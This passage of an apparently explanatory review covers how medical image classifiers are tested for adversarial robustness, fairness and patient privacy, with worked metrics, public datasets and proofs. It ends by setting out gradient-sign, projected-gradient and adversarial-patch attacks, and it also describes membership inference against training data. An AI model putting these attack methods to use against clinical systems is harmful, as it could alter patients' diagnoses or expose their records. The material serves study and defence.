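# Adversarial robustness, fairness and privacy of medical image classifiers: how they are tested and what studies report

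## Medical image classifiers and the three properties being tested

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for each condition it covers. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled examples. Researchers usually judge them by diagnostic accuracy, meaning how well the scores separate sick patients from healthy ones on images not used in training.

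A classifier can do well on that measure and still have faults that matter to a hospital. Someone may deliberately change the diagnosis by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. The classifier may miss disease more often in one group of patients than in another. Its answers may also reveal whose scans the developers trained it on. Researchers study these faults under the names adversarial robustness, fairness and privacy. Each field has its own definitions and reporting habits, and its figures are hard to interpret without knowing the researchers' assumptions.

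### From image to score to call

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey X-ray and three per pixel for a colour photograph. The network passes this grid through a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output. The weights are the model's parameters. During training, software compares the output with the correct label, computes the gradient (how much the error would rise or fall for a tiny change in each parameter) and nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. In the trained network the last layer yields one number z for each condition, and a fixed function squeezes z into a score s between 0 and 1:

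s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88.

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical medical image classifier. The network takes a chest X-ray shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels and returns 14 scores, for findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. When a patient has more than one view, it keeps the highest score for each finding.

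Classifiers for skin photographs, mammograms and fundus images (photographs of the retina) use much the same design. Pathology classifiers usually work on tiles, small squares cut from the scan of a stained tissue slide, because the whole scan is too large to process at once. When only one answer can be correct, as with types of tissue in a tile, the scores add up to 1 and the classifier chooses the answer with the highest score.

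A score is not yet a decision. Somebody has to pick an operating threshold t, and the classifier then calls an image positive if s is greater than t. Comparing the calls with the truth sorts the images into true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN), and two rates sum these up:

true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

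The true-positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of sick patients whom the classifier correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags, which equals one minus specificity. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient raises both rates.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One of Irvin's models had an AUC of 0.858 for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Given a random X-ray with atelectasis and a random one without, the model would score the one with atelectasis higher about 86 times in 100.

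The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it does not show how many patients the classifier will miss. Studies choose the threshold t in different ways. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, set it where sensitivity and specificity were about equal on validation images, which are held back for such choices. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, chose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Neither rule accounts for how much worse a missed cancer is than an unneeded follow-up scan.

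### Robustness

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. To make "slightly" exact, researchers fix a perturbation budget b, the largest change an attack may make, often per pixel. A budget of 4/255 means that on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels each pixel may move up or down by at most four. A classifier is robust at an image x if

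call(x′) = call(x) for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ b at every pixel i

Robustness is hard to check because it requires that every permitted alteration leave the call unchanged. A 320-by-320 image has 102,400 pixels, and nobody can try all the permitted combinations of changes to them. Researchers therefore use attack algorithms to search for a harmful alteration, but if a search finds none, a better one still might. An alteration flips the call only if it moves the score across the threshold t, so, other things being equal, the call is easier to flip for an image that scores just above t than for one that scores 0.99.

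Any result holds only for a threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients to find which pixels to alter. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't know the target model's parameters, so they create the altered image using a substitute model and then try it on the target. A classifier that withstands changes of up to 4/255 per pixel may still fail on a rotated image or one with a tumour pasted in, because such changes fall outside that limit.

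Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of images whose classification an attack changes. Some calculate it over all images, and others only over the images the classifier got right before the attack. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack turns 450 of those into errors, the success rate is 45% by the first method and 50% by the second. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly.

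### Equalised odds

The fairness condition that medical imaging studies often borrow comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, whose own case study was credit scoring. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if its call tells nothing about a patient's group once the true diagnosis is known. For two groups A and B, with Y = 1 for disease and Y = 0 for none:

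P(call positive | group A, Y = y) = P(call positive | group B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

This condition requires equal true-positive rates when y = 1 and equal false-positive rates when y = 0. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates.

Real classifiers never meet the condition exactly, so studies report an equalised-odds gap. Take a classifier with these rates:

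| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The gap is 0.10 if it is defined as the maximum of the two differences, and (0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.07 if it is defined as their mean. Wohlrapp and colleagues report the maximum, while *FairBalance* (2021), a paper on preparing training data, uses the mean and calls it the "average odds difference". If a paper reports a gap of 0.07 without defining it, readers can't compare it with other results. The mean can also understate the gap if it keeps the plus and minus signs. If group B's false-positive rate were 0.14 instead of 0.06, the signed mean would be (0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.03, although the two groups would be just as far apart as before.

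If each group in the example has 1,000 people, 100 of them sick, the classifier misses 15 sick people in group A and 25 in group B. It also wrongly flags 90 healthy people in group A and 54 in group B. Group B therefore has more missed disease and group A has more unnecessary follow-up, but a single gap figure does not show which group has more of which error.

The gap would not have been apparent from the AUC either. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.95 in group A and 0.94 in group B, so the classifier ranks patients almost equally well in both. Most of the gap arises because the shared threshold falls at different points in the two groups' score distributions, and another threshold would give a different gap. Hardt and colleagues give the condition under which the choice of threshold stops mattering: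 the score itself, not just the call, has to be independent of the group among patients with the same true diagnosis.

The choice of groups matters as much as the threshold. Wohlrapp and colleagues found average gaps of 0.05 by sex, 0.07 by race and 0.17 by age across their classification tasks, with age split in two at the median. Askari and Golnari, who also worked on CheXpert, used four age bands, and the largest difference among four bands is not comparable with the difference between two halves. Dividing patients into more groups also makes each group's estimate noisier. With only 40 sick patients in a group, a true-positive rate of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, which is more than the whole gap in the example. Picking the largest of many noisy differences then inflates the reported gap.

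Some studies measure only the error that most concerns the researchers, such as underdiagnosis. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with disease whom the model labels as having no finding. Chest X-ray classifiers often have a separate "No Finding" score, and Askari and Golnari compute the underdiagnosis rate as that score's false-positive rate, that is, among images that show a finding, the share that the model calls clear.

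### Privacy

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a given person's data helped to train a model. The attack works because neural networks tend to be slightly more confident about images they were trained on than about new ones. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied it on seven medical datasets in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. Their attacker already has the patient's image but can't see the classifier's parameters. The attacker sends the image to the classifier once and compares its confidence with that of reference models trained on similar data.

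The harm from revealing that someone's data was used to train a model depends on the training set. If the developers trained the model only on cancer patients, membership in the set reveals a cancer diagnosis. Learning that someone was among the general patients of a large hospital may be harmless.

The usual measure is again an AUC, with "was in the training set" in the place of "has the disease":

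θ = P(a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model not trained on it)

A θ near 1 means poor privacy, although a value near 1 would be good in a diagnostic test. Most earlier audits pooled all records into one figure, but Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset on random subsets of patients and estimated θ for each record separately. Patient-level attack success, which measures how reliably membership inference works on one particular patient, is the highest θ among that patient's records, because exposing one image exposes the person. This score can differ greatly from the average. If one patient in 100 has a θ of 1.0 and the rest have 0.5, the mean is 0.505, which looks like guessing, even though that one patient has no protection. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates also inflates the score slightly. When Askari and Golnari assigned membership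 at random, so that there was nothing to detect, the top 1% of patients still scored about 0.61 or more.

Differential privacy works from the other end. It does not measure how one attack performs but limits what any attack could learn. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

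P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, which Knolle and colleagues set to one divided by the number of records. Developers obtain the guarantee by adding random noise to the parameter updates during training. Because ε is an exponent, the permitted difference between the two probabilities grows quickly as ε increases. Leaving δ aside, at ε = 1 they can differ by a factor of 2.7, and an attacker who began at fifty-fifty can become at most 73% sure that the record was in the training set. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000 and the attacker's maximum certainty is 99.97%, so the guarantee itself rules out very little, even if no known attack comes near that level.

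The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's skill, but it depends on what counts as one record. If D and D′ differ in one image, a patient with two images gets a weaker guarantee, with ε roughly doubled. In PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray collection, patients have 2.37 images on average and one has 119.

Figures on robustness, fairness or privacy mean little unless they are reported with the same model's diagnostic accuracy. A classifier that labels every patient healthy would pass tests of all three, because altering an image would never change its output, its error rates would be the same in every group, and its output would reveal nothing about its training data.

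### What the public datasets allow

Most of the research relies on a few public image collections, and the properties researchers can test on each collection depend on the patient information it includes.

Every true-positive rate is calculated as if the labels were correct. For the large chest X-ray datasets, software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and nobody went through the images one by one. Irvin and colleagues' program for CheXpert first finds each mention of 14 observations in the summary section of the report, using phrase lists that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative ("no evidence of pulmonary edema") or uncertain ("may represent"). Finally, it combines the mentions of each observation into one label, which is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative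 if all are negative. If the report never mentions an observation, its label is left blank.

Uncertain labels are common. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter), 12.8% of the training studies have an uncertain label and 6.8% have a positive one. How users treat these uncertain labels affects the results. For atelectasis, Irvin's team got an AUC of 0.858 when they counted uncertain labels as positive and 0.811 when they counted them as negative. For consolidation, counting them as negative did better, with an AUC of 0.932 against 0.899. These differences are unreliable because the validation set had only 200 studies.

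Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, built the older chest X-ray collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), since extended to 14 diseases under the name ChestX-ray14. Their labelling software discards uncertain mentions of a disease as well as negated ones, so a report of possible pneumonia counts as no pneumonia. On 900 of their own reports that two people had marked by hand, 94.4% of the software's labels were right, and it found 94.4% of the findings. On reports from Indiana, the figures were 89.8% and 85.0%. Fewer than half of the positive pneumonia labels on the Indiana reports were right, though there were only a handful of cases.

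In *MIMIC-CXR*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released chest X-rays from a Boston hospital together with their reports. The labels came later, and *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* describes them as the output of the CheXpert program and a similar tool, NegBio. In *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) had physicians label 27% of the dataset's reports and trained a neural network on these to label the rest. The network's F1 score, a common measure of labelling accuracy, was 0.94 when every assigned label counted equally but 0.49 when every type of label counted equally, which suggests poor results on rare findings.

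All these checks compare the label with the report, so they cannot detect findings the radiologist left out. Bustos and colleagues warn that radiologists do not consistently report pacemakers, marks of old surgery or mild chronic changes. Fairness audits need to test whether such errors are equally common across patient groups.

The labels in EMBED, a mammography collection from Emory University in Atlanta, come from routine care. According to *The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)* (Jeong, Vey and colleagues, 2022), radiologists entered a standard assessment (the BI-RADS score) when they read each exam, and administrative staff added biopsy and surgery results by hand. Researchers who use EMBED choose their own definition of "no cancer". *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) required a negative screening result within 500 days, which left 8,126 patients,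 681 of them with cancer. *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (2025) counted women as negative if they had no diagnosis during the eight years the data cover.

In the table, "image-level privacy" means that one can test membership inference on single images but cannot group the images by patient.

| Dataset | Images | Source of the labels | Sex, age, race | Patient identifier | What one can test |
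|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays, 65,240 patients | Program reading reports; radiologists for the validation and test sets | Sex and age; race in a separate file | Yes | All three properties |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays, 65,379 patients | Two programs reading reports | All three, partly in separate files | Yes | All three properties |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 chest X-rays, 30,805 patients | Program reading reports | Sex and age | Yes | Robustness; equalised odds by sex and age; patient-level privacy |
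| PadChest | 160,868 chest X-rays, 67,625 patients | Physicians (27% of reports) and a neural network | Sex and birth year | Yes | Robustness; equalised odds by sex and age; patient-level privacy |
| HAM10000 (in the ISIC skin image archive) | 10,015 magnified skin images | Biopsy for over half; otherwise follow-up or expert opinion | Sex and age | No, only a lesion identifier | Robustness; equalised odds by sex and age; image-level privacy |
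| Fitzpatrick 17k | About 16,500 skin photographs | Two online dermatology atlases | None; skin type, judged by trained non-experts | No | Robustness; equalised odds by skin type; image-level privacy |
| APTOS 2019 | 3,662 labelled fundus photographs | Clinicians' grades on a five-step scale | None | No | Robustness; image-level privacy |
| EMBED (public part) | 480,323 mammograms, 23,253 patients | Radiologists' assessments and pathology results | Age and race; almost only women | Yes | All three properties, but not by sex |
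| Harvard FairVision | 30,000 fundus images, 30,000 patients | One disease or severity label per patient | All three | One image per patient | All three properties |
| MedMNIST v2 | 708,069 two-dimensional images in 12 sets, including colon pathology tiles | Taken over from the source datasets, sometimes simplified | None | No | Robustness; image-level privacy |

Harvard describes FairVision as having 10,000 patients for each of three eye diseases. To train one classifier on the whole set, Knolle and colleagues had to assume that no patient in one disease's cohort had either of the other two diseases. The number of patients in Fitzpatrick 17k is unknown, so they treated each photograph as coming from a different patient.

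MedMNIST is popular for robustness experiments because it is small and quick to use. In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) shrank every image to 28 by 28 pixels, which reduces an NIH chest X-ray from about a million pixels to 784. An attack's success rate on such small images at a perturbation budget of 4/255 is weak evidence of its success rate at the same budget on images at the resolution a hospital uses. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025) lists newer versions of up to 224 by 224 pixels, so readers can't tell the image size if a paper names only "MedMNIST".

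The four chest X-ray collections have an advantage over the rest because they come from different institutions, in California, Boston, Maryland and Alicante, and their lists of findings overlap. Researchers can therefore train a classifier on one collection and run an external test on another, using data from a hospital that supplied no training data. This test most closely matches the situation of a hospital considering buying a classifier that someone else trained.

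## What can be proved about robustness, fairness and privacy

Researchers can sometimes prove, without running an experiment, that no classifier can achieve two particular goals together, or that no attacker can exceed a certain success rate. But each proof depends on its assumptions, and some of the assumptions in this field fit hospitals poorly.

### Equal error rates and equally reliable positive calls

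The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a positive call is right, measured as the share of flagged patients who have the disease, or TP / (TP + FP). A hospital might reasonably want the PPV, the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR) each to be the same in every group. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that an imperfect classifier cannot equalize all three across groups when the disease is more common in one group than in another.

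The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's prevalence, the share of its members who have the disease. True positives make up p × TPR of the group and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. Among the flagged patients there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true one. Together these give

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Chouldechova was writing about scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but the equation holds for any yes-or-no test. If the TPR and PPV are the same in two groups, the FPR has to be higher where the disease is more common. Take 1,000 people from each of two groups, with a TPR of 0.8 and a PPV of 0.6 in both:

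| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 53 | 160 |
| False-positive rate | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Healthy people in the second group are nearly four times as likely to get a false alarm as those in the first. Lowering the second group's FPR to 0.06 while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would cut its TPR to 0.21, so the classifier would miss almost four in five of the group's sick patients. The hospital could instead require equalised odds, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups. A positive result would then be correct 47% of the time in the first group and 77% of the time in the second.

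The conflict grows with the gap between the prevalences. If they were 10% and 12% instead of 10% and 30%, the two false-positive rates would be 0.06 and 0.07, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in most audits. The conflict can also disappear if researchers build a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from every group. Then p is 0.5 for every group and all three quantities can match, but the conflict returns when the classifier is used on ordinary patients.

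Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They wanted scores to be calibrated in each group, meaning that of the patients with a score of 0.2, 20% have the disease. They also wanted sick patients to have the same average score in both groups, and healthy patients likewise. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence. So if sick patients score a on average and healthy patients score c, then p × a + (1 − p) × c = p, which rearranges to

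c = p / (1 − p) × (1 − a)

With a = 0.7 in both groups, healthy patients have an average score of 0.03 where the prevalence is 10% and 0.13 where it is 30%. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal prevalence or prediction is perfect (a = 1 and c = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

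Someone therefore has to choose which condition to give up, and the right choice depends on what a positive call leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look, and calibration for a score that a physician reads against one threshold. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false-positive rates are not in themselves unfair, because differences in prevalence produce them even when everyone is held to the same standard. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) supports this argument by pointing out, in the case of defendants, that the rate can change without any change for the people wrongly flagged. If the hospital in the table scanned another 700 healthy people from the second group, all of them easy to clear, the group's false-positive rate would halve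 to 0.11, but the same 160 people would still get a false alarm.

Chouldechova showed that when a positive call brings a penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties for people with the same true outcome. An unneeded biopsy is such a penalty. Even if positive calls are equally reliable in every group, healthy patients in a group with a higher false positive rate are more likely to be sent for one.

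### Fairness and distance from the decision boundary

A classifier's prediction is easiest to flip when the image is near the decision boundary, which separates positive from negative predictions. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that equalising accuracy between groups can move this boundary so that more images are close to it.

The model has one measurement per person and two groups of equal size. Measurements are normally distributed in both groups, with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 in the narrow group, and mean +1 and standard deviation K > 1 in the wide group. Everyone in the wide group is a positive case, and everyone in the narrow group is a negative one. The classifier labels a person positive if their measurement is above a threshold.

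For K = 3, their formulas put the most accurate threshold at 0.49. The threshold that gives both groups the same error rate is −1 + 2 / (K + 1) = −0.5, which is much nearer the middle of the narrow group, where people are densely packed. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.2, the effect is as follows:

| Share of the group | Threshold 0.49 | Threshold −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow group: wrong calls | 7% | 31% |
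| Wide group: wrong calls | 43% | 31% |
| Narrow group: correct calls an attack can flip | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Wide group: correct calls an attack can flip | 2.6% | 2.4% |

Tran and colleagues proved that, for a range of spreads and perturbation budgets, the fair threshold and the most robust threshold lie on opposite sides of the most accurate one, so making the classifier fairer makes it less robust. All the added vulnerability falls on the group with the narrower spread.

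The proof doesn't directly apply to equalised odds. In the model, group and diagnosis are the same thing, so equalising accuracy means matching one group's miss rate to the other group's false-alarm rate. Equalised odds instead compares sick patients in one group with sick patients in the other, and healthy patients with healthy patients. The proof also depends on the unequal spread, since the fair threshold and the most accurate threshold are the same when K = 1.

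The earlier example of an equalised-odds gap shows how the direction can vary. Group B had a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.06, against 0.85 and 0.10 in group A. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering group B's threshold until its FPR is 0.10 raises its TPR to 0.83 and nearly closes the gap. When 10% of the group is sick, a small shift in the score can then flip about a third more correct calls, because the threshold has moved towards the many healthy patients. When half the group is sick, the number hardly changes. A network can also become fairer by learning to recognise disease better in the group where it performed worst, which may move those patients away from the boundary.

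Tran and colleagues found the predicted pattern in neural networks trained on photographs of faces and everyday objects. As they enforced fairness more strongly, the average distance from the images to the decision boundary shrank, and attacks turned more correct classifications into errors. They reduced this conflict between fairness and robustness by capping the penalty that training assigns to badly misclassified examples, because a few such examples otherwise move the boundary a long way.

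An experiment on income records suggests that robustness and fairness are at least partly compatible. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, combined adversarial training with a limit on demographic parity, the difference between groups in the share of people called positive. With a moderate limit, their small neural network had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 71% under attack, compared with 63% after ordinary training and 74% after adversarial training alone. The limit roughly halved the difference in positive calls between men and women. However, on unaltered records, the true-positive rate went from 9 points higher for men to 9 points higher for women. Rivas and Frank proved that this can happen with any classifier, because equal shares of positive calls do not determine the difference in true-positive rates. Reporting demographic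 parity therefore does not show whether a classifier satisfies equalised odds.

### How far differential privacy limits an attacker

The definition of differential privacy leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of trained models that would make an attacker answer "yes, this record was in the training set". The chance of ending up in S is the attacker's true-positive rate if the record was there and the false-positive rate if it was not. The definition then gives

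TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, use the limit in this form. The definition also works with the two training sets swapped, which gives a mirror-image limit on how rarely the attacker can miss a member. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that the two limits together are equivalent to differential privacy. With δ at zero they also cap the attack's AUC at 1 / (1 + e^(−ε)):

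| Privacy budget ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.001 | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.01 | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.027 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.0074 | 0.074 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |

At a privacy budget of 1, an attacker who wrongly names one non-member in 1,000 as a member can correctly identify fewer than three members in 1,000. At a budget of 8, the same attacker could identify nearly all members without violating the guarantee. The limit applies to each record separately, including the most exposed patient's.

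Even a small allowance δ can permit a serious leak. A training procedure that publishes the whole dataset once in 100,000 runs and otherwise reveals nothing satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. Yet an attacker who answers "member" only for records in a published dataset is right every time. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows more generally that when δ is above zero, differential privacy limits the share of an attacker's "member" answers that are correct only if the attacker gives that answer often enough.

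These caps describe the worst case. Nobody can lower them in general, because, as *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out, an attacker reaches the limit on TPR minus FPR in some cases. Real attackers may fall far short. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on shopping records with a privacy budget (ε) of 10, which permits almost complete identification. They tried a simple attack, which had a true-positive rate of 7.8% at a false-positive rate of 5%, barely better than guessing. That result shows only that the true ε is between 0.04 and 10. A better attack would raise the lower figure.

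The upper figure depends on how it is calculated as well as on the model. For the same trained classifier, older methods of adding up the privacy loss gave budgets of 8,421 and 37,722, while the newest gave 10. A hospital can't compare two vendors' budgets without knowing how each vendor calculated its own.

Differential privacy also protects against an attacker who knows every other record in the training set, which few real attackers do. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) models attackers who know less, and offers their limited knowledge as a reason why large privacy budgets can stop attacks in practice. Differential privacy caps the risk, but the risk below that cap can differ between groups. In *Privacy for All*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found on four tabular datasets that differential privacy changed the differences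 in attack success between groups but did not remove them.

### Rare cases and memorisation

Membership inference works because models memorise some of their training data, so it would be convenient if they could do without. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that under certain conditions they can't, at least not without losing accuracy. He measures how far a training procedure memorises the label of an example by

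P(model is right about the example, if trained with it) − P(model is right about it, if trained without it)

If the model gets an image right in 95% of training runs that include it and in 30% of runs that leave it out, the memorisation score is 0.65.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as the different ways a disease can look on a scan. A few are common and a great many are rare, which is what "long tail" means. Suppose a training set of n images contains exactly one image of some unusual presentation. It may be a freak case that will never recur, in which case learning its label is useless. It may also come from a presentation that makes up about one case in n, and then learning the label will help with future patients. One image isn't enough to tell the two apart, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both. Formally,

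expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each one the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error. A model that can't memorise and has to guess among ten classes ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible.

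Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation. If an image has one of ten equally likely labels and the rest of the data give no clue to which, a model trained without that image guesses right 10% of the time. Under Feldman's inequality, a model trained privately with the image is right at most e^ε times as often, plus δ. Ignoring δ, that is at most 27% at a privacy budget (ε) of 1, and above a budget of about 2.3 the inequality sets no limit. For a yes-or-no finding with equally likely answers, a guess is already right half the time, so there is less accuracy to lose.

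Limiting memorisation raises error more for some groups than for others. In another of Feldman's examples, two groups have the same mix of 5,000 subpopulations, but one supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Limiting the memorisation score to 0.5, which corresponds to a privacy budget of about 1.8, adds at least 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's error and 3.5 to the smaller group's. The increase is greater for the larger group relative to its lowest possible error, which is 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for the smaller group. The number of subpopulations also matters, since the error of a group with 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subpopulations rises by 3.1 points.

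Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, proved a more extreme version. For privacy budgets below 1.11, they constructed data on which a private model can have an overall error of at most 2.5% and still do at least 50 percentage points worse on rare subpopulations. The result holds in the limit of infinitely large datasets, for models that make no mistakes on any subpopulation seen more than once. It also assumes that the subpopulations have nothing in common, so a model can't learn about one from another. The gap should be smaller for medical images, because a rare form of pneumonia still looks something like a common one.

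The usual method of private training also gives a reason to expect a loss of accuracy in small groups. At each step, the software computes a gradient for every image in a batch, clips (shortens) any that exceed a set length, adds them up and adds random noise. Suppose a batch has 95 common images with gradients of length 1 and 5 rare ones with gradients of length 10, because the model still gets them badly wrong. If the gradients within each group point the same way, they add up to length 95 for the common images and 50 for the rare ones. Clipping to length 1 reduces the rare images' total to 5. Noise of typical size 4 is then almost as large as that total, but small compared with the common images' 95. Clipping would not affect the rare images if their gradients were short.

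Fairness constraints can instead increase memorisation. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, imposed equalised odds on networks trained on synthetic data. The accuracy of membership inference on the smallest subgroup rose from 61.8% to 69.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The equalised-odds gap was 0.001 on the training data but 0.275 on new data, which suggests that the networks met the constraint largely by memorising the subgroup's examples.

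It is less certain whether Feldman's theorem describes ordinary datasets. In follow-up experiments on photographs of everyday objects, Feldman and a co-author found that removing memorised examples from the training set made the model markedly less accurate. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary extend to more typical data. Wrong labels are a further difficulty. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, a mislabelled example looks statistically the same during training as a useful example of a rare subpopulation. A network trained on chest X-ray labels that software took from reports may therefore memorise the software's mistakes along with the rare diseases.

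### Effect sizes in a clinical model

None of these proofs gives the size of an effect in a particular clinical model. The equation for the false-positive rate comes closest, because it is exact and a hospital can use its own figures in it. But p is the prevalence according to the labels, and if the labels miss more disease in one group, the result is wrong by an unknown amount. The distance to the decision boundary is hard to compute for a neural network, so Tran and colleagues used the difference between the model's two highest outputs instead. How much accuracy is lost by limiting memorisation depends on how often each subpopulation occurs, and Feldman notes that these subpopulations need not match any category people would recognise, so a hospital cannot simply count them.

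## Laboratory attacks on medical image classifiers

To measure how easily a classifier can be fooled, researchers alter test images within a perturbation budget and count the misclassifications. In the first medical studies, nearly every attack succeeded, but the attacker had either the model or a close copy of it. Later studies varied how similar the attacker's model was to the target, which greatly affects the results.

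### How the attacks work

Training uses gradients to adjust a network's parameters so that its error falls. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed and uses gradients to adjust the pixels so that the error rises. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, which Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, give in essentially this form:

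x_adv = x + b × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the error that training is meant to reduce, and b the perturbation budget. The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would increase the error. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so the attack brightens or darkens every pixel by exactly b.

Such small changes work because there are many of them and they all push the score in the same direction. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a 224-by-224 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get z. Changing each of the 50,176 pixels by 1/255 in the harmful direction changes z by 50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or about 2. That is enough to raise a score from 0.27 to 0.72. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out and z would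 typically move by only 0.009. Real networks are more complex, but they behave much like this example when the changes are very small.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller step size a:

x(t) = clip_b [ x(t−1) + a × sign(∇ₓ L(x(t−1), y)) ]

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient and moves each pixel by a. If a pixel is then more than b from its original value, the clip function sets it to the nearest edge of the permitted range. Ma and colleagues used 20 rounds with a step of b/10. Recomputing the gradient each round lets the attack follow the curves of the error function, which a single step can't do.

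Both formulas alter the image to increase the error for its correct label. A targeted attack instead reduces the error for one chosen wrong label. When there are only two possible labels, the two kinds of attack are equivalent.

Three variations recur in the medical studies. Momentum attacks add part of the earlier gradients to each new one, which steadies the direction and often helps the altered image fool models other than the one the attacker used. A universal attack looks for one pattern that works on many images. A patch attack changes a small area without limit and leaves the rest alone. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, look for the patch p that maximises

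E [ log P(wanted answer | A(p, x, l, r)) ]

where A pastes the patch onto image x at location l with rotation and scaling r. The average E runs over many images, locations and rotations, so the finished patch also works on images the attacker has never seen.

### The first medical studies

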